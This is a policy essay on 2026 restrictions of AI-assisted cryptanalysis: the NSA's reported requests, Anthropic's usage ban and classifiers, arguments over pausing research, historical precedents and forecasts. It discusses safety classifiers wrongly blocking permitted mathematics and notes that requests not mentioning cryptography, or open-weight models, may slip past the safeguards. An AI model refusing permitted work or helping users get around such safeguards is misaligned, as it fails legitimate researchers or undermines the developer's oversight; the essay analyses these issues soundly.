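The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies and that its work with the companies protected them (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). With that protection, the agency said, the companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

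The agency denied trying to slow AI as a whole but did not address the specific reports. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, pointed out that it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could ask for a pause in one sensitive field and still believe that it was not slowing AI overall.

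### Anthropic's rule of 8 December

Anthropic published its rule for customers the same day, combining a ban in the usage policy with safeguards that block requests. Anthropic did not mention the NSA in the notice. The rule resembles the limit on commercial customers that the NSA had reportedly proposed, but the two companies had already promised new safeguards on 5 December, so it is unclear whether the agency asked for this version.

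The ban prohibits customers from using Claude to "develop novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The words "novel or improved" seem to allow the study of published attacks, and "widely used" seems to exempt attacks on cryptography that nobody has adopted. But the ban also covers using Claude to "solve the mathematical problems its security relies on". Read literally, this forbids even a number theorist with no interest in RSA from using Claude to search for a fast factoring method. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* confirmed that the usage policy took effect immediately.

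The safeguards apply to Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not list its Sonnet models among them, although Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models that found the flaw in SpoC during the summer's tests. The ban covers Claude generally, so the other models may rely on the usage policy and older safeguards.

According to the notice, the safeguards cover research aimed at new ways to break widely used cryptography. The examples include attacks on current standards and their post-quantum replacements, as well as "the design of secure communication protocols", which could mean attacking a protocol's design or designing one. In July, Anthropic had listed research tests of the protocols that protect web traffic as low-risk work that its classifiers should often allow. The December safeguards probably block some of that work.

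The rule applies to every customer, including those in the Cyber Verification Program. Blocked requests will soon carry the label "cryptanalysis", so users should at least be able to tell which rule they triggered. This improves on the hidden limit on AI research that Anthropic withdrew in June.

Anthropic does not intend to restrict ordinary security work. Programmers may still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptographic code and update old code to current practice. They may also replace outdated cipher suites (the sets of methods two machines use to secure a connection) and fix weak random seeds (the starting values from which a program generates its keys). Researchers may still develop quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography.

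The wording suggests how the rule would treat customers who tried to repeat some of the work that AI systems did in 2026.

| Work | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Finding a programming error in software that uses a sound method | Allowed |
| Improving an attack on the post-quantum standard ML-KEM | Banned |
| Improving an attack on AES with seven of its ten rounds | Probably banned, although nobody uses the seven-round version |
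| Breaking a candidate such as HAWK | Unclear, because nobody had deployed it but it might have become a standard |
| Factoring an 896-bit number with faster software | Unclear, because the mathematics is old but the software is an improvement |
| Proving a theorem in number theory with no known use in code-breaking | Allowed by the ban, but the safeguards may block it |

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in the last row, warning that the safeguards may block work that breaks no rule, including the design of new cryptography and mathematical research that overlaps with it, "like number theory and computational complexity theory". It says separately that the safeguards may also flag permitted work by mistake. More accurate classifiers would reduce those mistakes but might not help a mathematician whose legitimate question looks exactly like a codebreaker's. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's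 programming tool, can report a mistaken block with a feedback command.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of Opus sessions, or fewer than 60 in every million, compared with the 0.03% or so of traffic it estimated in June for its hidden limit on AI research. The figure is low mainly because few customers do this kind of research. If one Opus session in 10,000 involved research on cryptography or closely related mathematics, that would be 100 sessions in every million, and 60 blocked sessions would be more than half of them. Anthropic gave no estimate for Fable or Mythos, which researchers may be more likely to choose for hard mathematics.

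Before the announcement, Grubbs, who studies cryptography at the University of Michigan, had already heard from colleagues that advanced models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. These reports are second-hand and do not identify the models, but they suggest that at least one company may have tightened enforcement before it changed its written rules.

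### What other developers have announced

OpenAI has made the public commitment closest to Anthropic's rule. In the joint statement of 5 December, it promised safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography, but did not define the forbidden work, name the models or estimate how many users would notice. Its safeguards had already blocked tests of GPT-5.6 on CryptanalysisBench in July.

Google endorsed the migration on 2 December, and Reuters reported that the company had paused its own research. Neither shows whether customers can use its Gemini models for cryptanalysis, because Google could pause its research without changing what it sells.

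xAI was not among the eight companies that endorsed the government's call, and Reuters did not name it among those that had paused. That is not evidence that its models will help with cryptanalysis, since a company may restrict a subject without announcing it.

Developers of open-weight models can write a similar ban into a licence or train a future model to refuse, but neither step restricts copies people already have. Customers Anthropic turns away can therefore still get some help from a model such as GLM-5.2, though it scored well below Mythos 5 on CryptanalysisBench.

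### Altman and Smith on the government's role

Sam Altman supported government direction more clearly in public than any other head of an AI company. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such sensitive work happens and "who sees what when". This remark also supports the anonymous reports, because Altman spoke of the government's decision as already made. He described encryption as "a little bit of special case", so he may not have favoured the same arrangement for other subjects.

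On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further, calling for legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI abilities in an essay and a speech in Washington. AsiaOne's *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, quotes his proposal that uses such as breaking encryption be "off limits to private parties". According to Grubbs, Smith suggested that government institutions and national laboratories might keep these abilities for themselves.

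Smith compared this with existing rules for radiation and disease. Hospitals and nuclear power plants can use radiological technology that is forbidden to ordinary people, and laboratories can study dangerous pathogens under strict rules. But many of those hospitals, plants and laboratories are private, so the comparison supports a milder restriction than he proposed. Under similar rules for cryptanalysis, a private company or university could qualify for a licence.

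He also wanted cloud providers to verify who buys their computing power and watch for signs of misuse, as banks do with customers and their transactions. This could cover people who run open-weight models on rented machines, to whom Anthropic's rule cannot be applied. But factoring a large number and training an ordinary scientific model may both look like heavy use of graphics processors, so providers might have to inspect customers' work closely to tell them apart.

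Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate next year, said on 7 December that AI legislation was a "medium term" priority because it will take time to write. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. For now, the restrictions depend on company policies and government requests. Companies have reason to honour those requests because the government can delay their models by other means, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

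### Differences from biology and hacking

In biology, Anthropic published a capability threshold in September 2023 and activated its strongest safeguards 20 months later. For hacking, it wrote a detailed usage rule in August 2025 and released Fable 5 with blocks specific to hacking in June 2026. For cryptanalysis, customers learned of the ban and its safeguards on the same day, less than five months after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES.

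The government's order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, and Anthropic disputed it publicly. With cryptography, officials reportedly made their requests privately, weeks before any company announced a rule. The closest precedent is the 2025 nuclear classifier, which Anthropic built with a government agency before announcing it. But nuclear weapons design was already secret by law, whereas academics have published cryptanalysis openly for decades.

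Safeguards on biology and hacking had mainly limited customers. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws while the public had no access to it. In cryptography, however, the companies' own researchers reportedly had to pause their work first, and customers faced the new ban about two months later.

Anthropic attributes the rule to the "accelerating mathematical capabilities" of advanced models, but its notice gives no test score or capability threshold that triggered it. Existing thresholds for hacking may be broad enough to include cryptanalysis. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, and a practical attack on an internet standard could qualify. CryptanalysisBench could supply a more specific measure. Without such a measure in the notice, customers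 cannot tell what level of ability led to the ban or what evidence would lead Anthropic to relax it.

Even vetted users cannot get an exemption from the ban. Biological research companies can apply for an exemption from Anthropic's biology classifiers, and approved security teams can use Claude to develop exploits. Anthropic has not explained in the notice why cryptanalysts cannot get a similar exemption. One possible reason is that checking a customer's identity reduces the risk of deliberate misuse but does not keep a discovery secret. A leaked weakness in a common encryption method could remain useful to attackers for years, unlike most software flaws.

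The NSA's reported clearance proposal would create a form of verified access for people in the AI industry, but the government would choose who qualified. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so HAWK's designers at Leiden and CWI in the Netherlands would probably have struggled to get one, even to study an attack on their own method.

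## The case for and against the cryptography restrictions

The NSA has not published a case for pausing AI research on cryptography, but others have defended parts of the policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that AI's abilities in mathematics and cryptography were improving rapidly and "our safeguards need to keep pace", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, wants the government to set the rules, because someone has to and it is "by far the best equipped". Together with the fears that officials described to reporters, these remarks suggest an argument for delay:

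1. A break in widely used cryptography would harm nearly everyone.
2. Moving to new cryptography takes years.
3. Someone could steal or leak a method of breaking the old kind.
4. Only a few developers can find such methods yet.
5. So if those developers stop looking, and stop their customers from looking, everyone else gains time to migrate.

### What a break would harm

The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, writes that cryptography protects everything people do online that involves money. AI models have exploited weaknesses in cryptographic security techniques, and the patches disrupted banks and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a CBS News report summarised in Inquisitr's *Anthropic bars Claude from research to break encryption* (2026). News of a weakness can also do damage, as when the government's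 warning of 2 December set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

The first premise therefore holds for a practical attack on a widely used method, but most cryptanalysis produces much milder results. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, JP Aumasson (2026) judged that Anthropic's attack on seven rounds of AES posed no threat to the full cipher. He thought Claude Mythos Preview's failed search for a stronger attack might matter more. A ban on such work would also prevent searches like this one, which give some reassurance that a cipher is secure.

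The harm would also depend on who had the attack. Mowshowitz expects China would use it quietly for espionage and possibly as leverage, because visibly wrecking the internet would hurt China too. Governments and companies with valuable secrets would suffer first. Criminals would have less reason for restraint, so the danger to ordinary bank customers would grow as the method spread.

### How much time migration needs

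NIST usually estimates that a new standard takes 10 to 20 years to come into full use, but some companies can move much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems should be ready before that. Hospitals, small firms and makers of long-lived equipment will probably take longer, and they would benefit most from a delay.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, accepts that the world needs to upgrade its encryption but criticises how the government has handled it. He said in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) that experts had known for some time that the old encryption would need replacing, and that the upgrade "shouldn't have happened in this rushed manner". He also wants the government to give much clearer information. A hospital that doesn't know which of its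 encryption methods are weak can't decide which machines to replace first, so secrecy leaves it less of the delay to use for upgrading.

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems to migrate and migrates 40 a month. If a hostile group finds the attack after nine months, the company will have migrated 360 systems, leaving 640 exposed. If a pause at the leading AI companies delays the discovery by six months, the company will have migrated 600. But the pause might also slow migration, because engineers can't use the best models for some of the work or because managers see no urgent danger. If the company migrated 24 systems a month, it would still have migrated 360 by the time of the discovery. The pause would help this company only if it slowed migration by less than 40%.

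News of weaknesses can speed up migration. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google and the software community Mozilla accelerated their migration plans after the December announcement. The government would have had less to announce if the AI companies had never looked for weaknesses.

Delay also does more to prevent forged signatures than to protect data that has already been sent. An adversary may already have a copy of a medical record that crossed the internet last year. If that record must stay private for a decade, the old encryption has to last the whole decade, so a one-year pause does little to protect it. A forged signature is useful only while browsers and phones still accept the old signature method, so a year's delay could prevent many forgeries.

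### Theft and leaks

VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' code-breaking work. The simplest argument for stopping the research as well as keeping its results secret is that no one can steal a discovery from a company that hasn't made it.

Mowshowitz doubts that the cryptography restrictions remove much of the risk. AI companies have always put far more effort into improving their models in general than into breaking encryption, and the general improvement continues. A spy who stole a model's weights could use the model to find attacks on encryption.

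One reasonable reply is that an attack is easier to steal than a model. A model's weights are bulky and slow to steal, whereas an attack may fit in a short document that one employee could remember. A thief who stole a model would also need a great deal of computing power to run it, and might have to search for weeks to find an attack. Stopping the research therefore removes the item that is easiest to steal. This benefit is smaller if the companies can keep a few results secure, and they say they have restricted access to the ones they already have.

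Mowshowitz worries that a sufficiently strong cryptographic break would let China into the networks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, where it could steal their models. If so, the companies have a reason to keep looking for their own weak points, because they need to find them before China does.

### Chinese models and the "monopoly over math"

Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, attacked the premise that only a few developers can find such methods. In a post on X that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that "ignorance is NOT bliss". Carter argued that if American laboratories stop, Chinese open-weight models will make the same discoveries six to nine months later, and their users may not warn anyone. He said early research at the American companies at least makes early warning possible.

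Mowshowitz puts the gap at closer to 12 months, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates of only 90 days. Anthropic had reportedly been on hold for about two months by early December, so these figures would leave it with a lead of about ten months, four to seven months, or one month. The estimates are based largely on models' general ability, but CryptanalysisBench offers a little direct evidence about cryptanalysis. In July, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke about three-quarters as many of the methods with known practical attacks as Claude Mythos 5 did. But reproducing a known attack is easier than finding a new one, and the companies' unreleased models were probably stronger than Mythos 5.

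*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a broader version of Carter's argument. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who received the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories", and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She objects to slowing discovery, but she welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies and accepts careful disclosure, including time to assess a discovery and protect systems before the details come out.

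Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. That technique usually relies on lattices, so she has a commercial interest in the public trusting them. Her argument nevertheless implies that researchers should attack lattices as hard as they can.

Soghoian puts the case against the restrictions most briefly, saying there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (quoted at the head of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted mathematics for decades and that, in practice, "you can largely ban this style of math". He mentions illegal numbers, which are against the law to publish, usually because they encode something such as a secret key.

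The best-known case of an illegal number counts against this reply. In 2007 the group that controlled the copy protection on high-definition film discs tried to remove a leaked 128-bit key from websites, and angry users posted it all over the internet. But suppressing a number that people already have is much harder than keeping them from finding a new attack, especially if finding it requires a model that only a few companies run. The history of secret cryptography also gives Mowshowitz some support, since differential cryptanalysis stayed out of public view for about 16 years.

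Soghoian and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions. A permanent monopoly looks impossible, but the case for delay depends only on a temporary one. A ten-month lead would help many organisations migrate, while a one-month lead would help very few.

### What builds up during a pause

Mowshowitz estimates that telling the three leading companies to stop will gain between a few months and a year or two. During that time, nobody responsible will know what else is breakable, and defenders will find it harder to persuade others to act. Each new general model will be better at mathematics than the last, so the number of attacks a model could find in a week will grow even though nobody asks it to look. When someone does ask, many cryptographic methods could be broken in quick succession.

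This is the most serious objection to a long pause, because it implies that the danger at the end increases with the length of the pause. The objection is weaker if users migrate to new methods in time. A hundred new attacks on RSA would do little damage to a world that had stopped using it, apart from exposing old recordings of encrypted traffic. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the post-quantum replacements, which people will still be using when the pause ends.

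Anthropic's ban also covers attacks on those replacements. The government is telling everyone to adopt them, and a flaw in one would be much easier to fix if it were found in 2027 than in 2032, when it would be built into far more equipment. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results expected further improvements soon. A restriction meant to protect the migration makes more sense for the methods people are leaving than for the ones they are adopting. The counter-argument is that browsers and messaging apps already protect real traffic with ML-KEM, so a practical attack on it would also do immediate harm.

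Matt Blaze (2026), whose 1994 discovery helped defeat the Clipper chip, rejects the idea of a pause. He wrote on 30 November that cryptography improves "precisely because new discoveries are made", including disruptive ones, and that nobody can declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers. He was defending Anthropic's search for such discoveries, though he otherwise had little good to say about the AI industry. Eight days later, Anthropic stopped its customers from using Claude to make such discoveries.

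Mowshowitz would still pause despite the drawbacks he describes, "if the consequences are bad enough". He also thinks that only a general slowdown in AI development could delay the problem by much more than a year, since any sufficiently capable model will be able to break codes.

### Repair work and the future of academic cryptography

Paul Grubbs, a Michigan cryptographer, calls the safety concerns legitimate but thinks the restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. His first objection is that badly designed safeguards would take the best tools away from engineers when they need them most, after someone finds a weakness. The engineers then have to work out what the weakness implies, identify the systems it affects, compare alternatives and design secure replacements.

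Anthropic's rule avoids part of this problem because it permits routine updates, which make up most of the migration. The objection is stronger where no replacement is ready. For example, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum combines many elliptic-curve signatures into one short signature, which none of the three post-quantum standards that NIST issued in 2024 can do. Someone has to design a substitute and look for attacks on it, but Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block the design of new cryptography.

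Grubbs expects large companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. The prediction is plausible because Anthropic gave its hacking model to large partners first, although nobody has an exemption from the company's ban so far. Small security companies would then have to compete against firms with much better tools.

He thinks the early effects on universities will look trivial, with professors grumbling about going back to pen and paper. Then some American cryptographers will move to Europe, others will join AI companies and work largely in secret, and talented foreign students will stop coming to the United States. In the long run, he fears the NSA could end independent academic cryptography, which it has sought to do at various times for half a century.

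These are forecasts, and some steps are weaker than others. Moving to Europe would help only with rules that bind people in the United States, such as the clearance requirement the NSA is reportedly considering. It would not restore access to Claude, because Anthropic's rule applies to customers everywhere. Researchers also managed without AI until very recently, but the attack on HAWK showed that a model can already find what specialists have missed. If results like that become common, cryptographers without such a model will quickly fall behind, and the reviewers of new codes will be weaker than the attackers.

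The harm to academic research would also weaken a check on the government. Independent cryptographers found the flaw in Clipper, and few of them would have had the access to find it or the freedom to publish it if they had needed the NSA's approval.

### Trust in the NSA

Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, it can benefit from weaknesses that nobody repairs. Besides Clipper, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed that the NSA had secretly tried to undermine cryptographic protections. One of its targets was Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers.

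Computers need random numbers to make cryptographic keys. Dual_EC_DRBG generated these numbers using two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between the points could take a short sample of the output, predict the numbers that followed and work out the keys. NIST eventually withdrew the standard. Under the proposal that the NSA get a first look at important discoveries, the agency would learn of new weaknesses before the people who could fix them.

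The NSA's recent conduct is some evidence in its favour. It could have kept quiet about the weaknesses and used them, but it warned the public and urged a move to methods that the companies say are unaffected. Axios also described it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. A rule-maker with less to gain from weak encryption might know less about it.

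Another problem is that, according to Democracy Now!, it is unclear what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. Companies can agree to a request that has no legal backing, but then outsiders cannot appeal it and the agency does not have to justify it in court.

Castro's alternative is open research with responsible disclosure, in which the discoverer tells the affected organisations privately, gives them time to fix the problem and then publishes. This works well for software, where a fix may take weeks. But a patch can't repair the mathematics of a weak code, so the private period might have to last for years, and other people could find the same weakness in that time. The alternative is therefore close to what the companies are already doing with their December findings. The remaining disagreement is over whether the companies should keep looking for weaknesses, and whether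 anyone else may use the models to do so.

### Designing a code by attacking it

People who design codes spend much of their time trying to break codes, so a company would find it hard to settle this by letting customers do the first but not the second.

1. The designer chooses a mathematical problem that seems hard and builds a method on it.
2. The designer looks for the fastest attack on the method and estimates how many steps it takes.
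3. The designer chooses a key size that makes this attack unaffordable, typically at least 2¹²⁸ steps.
4. The designer tries to prove that anyone who could break the method could also solve the underlying problem.
5. Other cryptographers repeat the second step as aggressively as they can.

Suppose the best attack on a cryptographic method with *n* unknowns takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps. The designer needs 427 unknowns to make the attack take 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone then finds an attack that takes 2^(0.25*n*) steps, breaking the 427-unknown version takes only about 2¹⁰⁷, and the designer needs 512 unknowns to get back to 2¹²⁸. The designer cannot choose between 427 and 512 without working out how fast an attack could be, and an AI model that does this well has improved the attack.

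HAWK is another example, with real figures. Aumasson reports that Anthropic's attack cut the estimated security of HAWK-512 from its target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. A loss of 20 bits means an attack needs about a million times less computation. Although the result was bad for HAWK's designers, it was useful to anyone choosing a standard.

Work on security proofs can't be cleanly separated from work on attacks either. Aumasson expects language models to find mistakes in security proofs, and such a mistake can reveal an attack, as it did with the post-quantum candidate KINDI. Goldwasser hopes AI will help discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a code. A researcher looking for such a limit on factoring might ask a model many of the same questions as one looking for a shortcut, and would not know in advance which one exists.

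Defenders of the restrictions recognise that designing cryptography requires attacking it. Altman said on the podcast where he endorsed government control that designers of new algorithms still have to "figure out where attacks are", and that those attacks can probably be applied to older algorithms in many ways. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Critics argue from this that a ban on attacks will damage design, whereas Altman used it to explain why the government needs to be closely involved.

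Rule-writers could decide what to restrict in several ways, each with a flaw. They could permit attacks on cryptographic methods that nobody uses yet, but an attack on a new lattice method may also work on a deployed one. They could permit attacks only on small or weakened versions, but codebreakers normally start with those and then extend the attack. They could let a model estimate the resources an attack would need without writing the program, but for a new attack the idea behind the estimate is the dangerous part. They could also give vetted cryptographers full access, which Anthropic has not offered. This would preserve the research, as it does for penetration testers, but more people might leak a result.

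### The 0.006% estimate

The burden on researchers depends on how much permitted work the safeguards block. Anthropic has published only an estimate that they affect less than 0.006% of all Opus sessions, or fewer than 60 in every million, and most Opus sessions have nothing to do with mathematics.

Suppose 5 in every 100,000 sessions (0.005%) concern cryptography or number theory. A filter that blocked all of them would still affect less than 0.006% of all sessions. Anthropic's estimate would be correct, even though no cryptographer or number theorist could use the model for work in those fields. The next table shows how the result changes with the share of such sessions, assuming all the blocks fall on them.

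| Share of all sessions on cryptography or number theory | Such sessions per million | Share of them the filter could block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 50 | All |
| 0.01% | 100 | Up to 60% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Up to 6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | Up to 0.6% |

Anthropic has not published the share, so the estimate could mean anything from a minor nuisance to a near-total block. Even a low rate adds up for someone who uses the model every day. If the filter stopped 5% of a number theorist's sessions at random, they would have about a 64% chance of at least one interruption in 20 sessions.

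The estimate also doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistakes. Suppose the filter caught every attempt to find a new attack, and these made up 5 of the 50 blocked sessions in the first row. If the other 45 were ordinary research, 90% of the blocks would have been mistakes.

A few more numbers would show which of these cases is closest to the truth:

- how many sessions concern cryptography, number theory or complexity theory, counted separately for Opus, Fable and Mythos
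- what share of those sessions the safeguards block
- what share of the blocked sessions were real attempts to break widely used cryptography
- how many such attempts get through

Anthropic has the logs needed for the first two. For the third, it could ask outside cryptographers to judge a random sample of blocked sessions, with users' permission or with identifying details removed. The fourth is harder because successful evasions look like ordinary traffic. Testers would have to disguise requests for attacks they already knew about and count how many the model answered.

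Those figures would measure how much the restrictions hinder researchers and how well the filter works. Whether the delay is worth that burden depends on how quickly freely available models are catching up at cryptanalysis and how fast banks, websites and device makers are replacing the old methods. Outsiders could track both, the first by running CryptanalysisBench on each new open-weight release. A short pause would be easier to justify if open models were far behind and migration was quick. If open models had nearly caught up, or if few organisations were using the extra time to migrate, the pause would mostly hold back the people who report what they find.

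## Whether mathematics and other fields will follow

How long restrictions on AI cryptanalysis last will depend largely on rival suppliers and on how fast users can protect themselves. Similar conditions shaped earlier controls, and the table compares twelve cases on six such conditions. "Suppliers" means those who could provide the technology or do the work, and "remedy" means what the people at risk could do to protect themselves.

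| Case | Harm shown when rules began | Suppliers | Telling harmful from harmless | Remedy and time needed | Who bore most of the cost | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Bombs used in 1945 | A few governments | Fairly easy for weapons, hard for basic physics | None | Government scientists and contractors | Strong | Lasted, but eased for industry |
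| Academic cryptography, from 1977 | Only in secret evidence | Few, then more | Hard | New codes, years | Academics | Voluntary | Stayed small |
| Encryption exports | Little public evidence | Many | Hard | Other surveillance | Software companies | Weak | Retreated |
| Fast computers | Indirect | Many | Hard | None specific | Computer makers | Weak | Retreated |
| Communications satellites | One disputed case | Few | Fairly easy | None quick | Satellite makers | Strong | Expanded, then retreated |
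| Intrusion software | Spyware abuses | Many | Hard | Patches, weeks | Security companies | Weak | Narrowed |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Few, then many | Fairly easy | Containment, one to two years | Biologists, then biotechnology companies | Through grants | Retreated |
| Dangerous pathogens | Anthrax letters | Many laboratories | Hard | Vaccines, months to years | Researchers | Strong for funded work | Expanded |
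| AI persuasion | None on a large scale | Several | Hard | Unclear | AI companies | Weak | OpenAI stopped tracking it |
| AI and biology | No known attack | Few, with open models behind | Hard | Vaccines, months to years | Biologists | Closed models only | Expanded |
| AI hacking | Real attacks | Few, with open models behind | Hard | Patches, days to months | Security testers | Closed models only | Expanded, with vetted access |
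| AI cryptanalysis | Weaknesses, no known attack | Few, with open models behind | Hard | New codes, years | Cryptographers and mathematicians | Closed models only | Expanded |

### What went with expansion and retreat

The clearest pattern is that controls weakened where they burdened companies with products to sell, as with encryption, computers, satellites and security tools. Controls on nuclear design and dangerous pathogens lasted or grew, and these mainly burdened scientists, many of whom depended on government money. Recombinant DNA also fits the pattern, since the new biotechnology companies joined researchers in pressing for looser rules.

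Rival suppliers also mattered. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and buyers could link cheap computers into a cluster, so American limits on encryption and high-performance computers mostly reduced American companies' sales. Satellites are a partial exception because only a few companies made them, but the strict rules still lasted just 15 years.

For cryptanalysis, these two conditions suggest different outcomes. Cryptographers and mathematicians have little commercial power, which makes a lasting restriction more likely. But open models are probably only months behind, so the situation looks more like encryption in the 1990s.

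The other four conditions explain less. Biologists accepted limits on recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, while governments narrowed the intrusion software rule although spyware had already hurt dissidents. Controls on pathogens, where remedies are slow, have lasted, but AI companies also restricted hacking, where a patch may take days. The satellite rule did not survive, although it was enforced well. Harmful work was hard to recognise in nine of the twelve cases, so that difficulty cannot explain why those nine had different outcomes. It seems to have had more effect on the form of the rules, by encouraging officials and companies to vet users.

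Twelve cases can prove very little, because six conditions with two values each allow 64 combinations, most of which never occurred. Scoring the six conditions by coin toss would still give about a 21% chance that at least one matched the outcome, or its exact opposite, in ten or more cases. The scores are also debatable. For example, safeguards use up AI companies' computing power and annoy their customers, and counting the companies as the main losers would weaken the pattern. Nor are the cases independent, since most are American and the same few companies are behind all four AI cases. The table probably also omits successful secrecy, because outsiders don't know about it.

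### Limits on the problems behind codes

The narrowest way to restrict mathematics is to name the problems that cryptography relies on, such as factoring, discrete logarithms and learning with errors. Anthropic has already done this by banning the use of Claude to solve the mathematical problems behind widely used cryptography, and OpenAI has promised similar safeguards. These limits burden a small group, and the government favours caution. There is perhaps an 85% chance that Anthropic and at least one rival will still limit such work at the end of 2027.

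A legal requirement is much less likely, perhaps 20% by then. The NSA is not publicly arguing for one, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes accounts that it asked companies to pause.

A criminal attack that used a newly found weakness would make both company limits and a law more likely. The company limits would lose much of their purpose if an open model found the same weaknesses, or if most users had moved to new methods. After such a move, a company could drop factoring from its list and keep lattices, which the new methods depend on.

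Even a narrow list would keep changing. Each newly adopted kind of cryptography adds a problem to it, and a break can come from mathematics that nobody would have listed. The 2022 attack on the post-quantum candidate SIKE used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, long before SIKE existed.

### Wider blocking by accident

Anthropic warns that its safeguards may stop work in number theory and computational complexity theory, so they will almost certainly block some work by accident. Lattice theory is at risk for the same reason. It is unclear how much work the safeguards will stop.

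Many number theorists study the class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in an extended number system. A fast way to compute class groups for certain systems would also factor ordinary whole numbers. Complexity theorists who hope to prove that a problem is hard usually begin by looking for fast methods and studying why they fail. In lattice theory, finding the densest way to pack spheres involves some of the same questions about short distances between lattice points that a codebreaker asks. A classifier that reads only the request would often be unable to tell mathematical research from codebreaking.

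Wybitul acknowledges this difficulty in the proposal for verified access, where he concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that harmless work needs. In biology, a developer can restrict laboratory protocols and leave the general principles open. A proof has no separate protocol to restrict, because anyone who understands the method can usually program it.

Mistaken blocks should do limited damage. Anthropic cut the rate of mistaken refusals from its biology classifiers by a factor of about eight in a year. AI companies also have a reason to keep mathematicians as customers, because they want credit for famous theorems. And a mathematician blocked by one company can try another's model. The chance that mistaken blocks will drive a large share of number theorists away from the leading commercial models by the end of 2027 is therefore perhaps 20%.

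That estimate should rise if OpenAI and Google adopt equally broad filters, since open models would then be mathematicians' only alternative. It should fall if Anthropic exempts vetted mathematicians or publishes the share of mathematical sessions it blocks. Professional societies could help by collecting examples of refused work, because individual complaints rarely show how common a problem is.

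### A hard case: finding short vectors

In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a method for factoring polynomials, such as splitting *x*² − 1 into (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). Its core, now called LLL after their initials, takes long vectors that describe a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, and finds shorter vectors that describe the same lattice.

In two dimensions, repeated subtraction can find short vectors in a lattice, such as the one generated by (5, 8) and (8, 13). Subtracting the shorter vector from the longer gives (3, 5), and repeating this with the two shortest vectors each time gives (2, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and finally (1, 0). The last two vectors generate the same points as the original pair, an ordinary square grid. In hundreds of dimensions, simple subtraction no longer works, and the LLL algorithm finds vectors that are fairly short but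 seldom the shortest.

LLL has many peaceful uses. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used it in 1985 to disprove the Mertens conjecture in number theory, and engineers use lattice reduction in satellite positioning and wireless receivers. Cryptographers also used LLL to break several early alternatives to RSA. Designers of today's lattice standards choose key sizes by estimating what stronger algorithms based on it could break.

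Suppose an engineer in 2027 asks an AI model for a better way to decode radio signals, and the model finds a much stronger form of the LLL algorithm that also weakens ML-KEM, the standard that protects traffic in browsers and messaging apps.

A rule based on purpose would allow the work because the engineer has no interest in codes, even though the result would help a codebreaker just as much. Blocking the work based on its subject would also deprive every peaceful user of the result. Anthropic's ban contains both kinds of rule, since it forbids developing methods to break codes and separately forbids solving the problems behind them. The safeguards might still miss this request because it doesn't mention cryptography, so someone would have to notice the connection.

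The least damaging response would probably be to let the engineer use the method but delay publication while browsers and apps move to larger keys. Recording the date would protect the engineer's credit, and Gregory Breit's committee made physicists a similar promise in 1940. But this works only if someone competent sees the result before it spreads, which a filter on requests cannot ensure. The delay would also hold up improvements to radios, and other engineers might find the method in the meantime.

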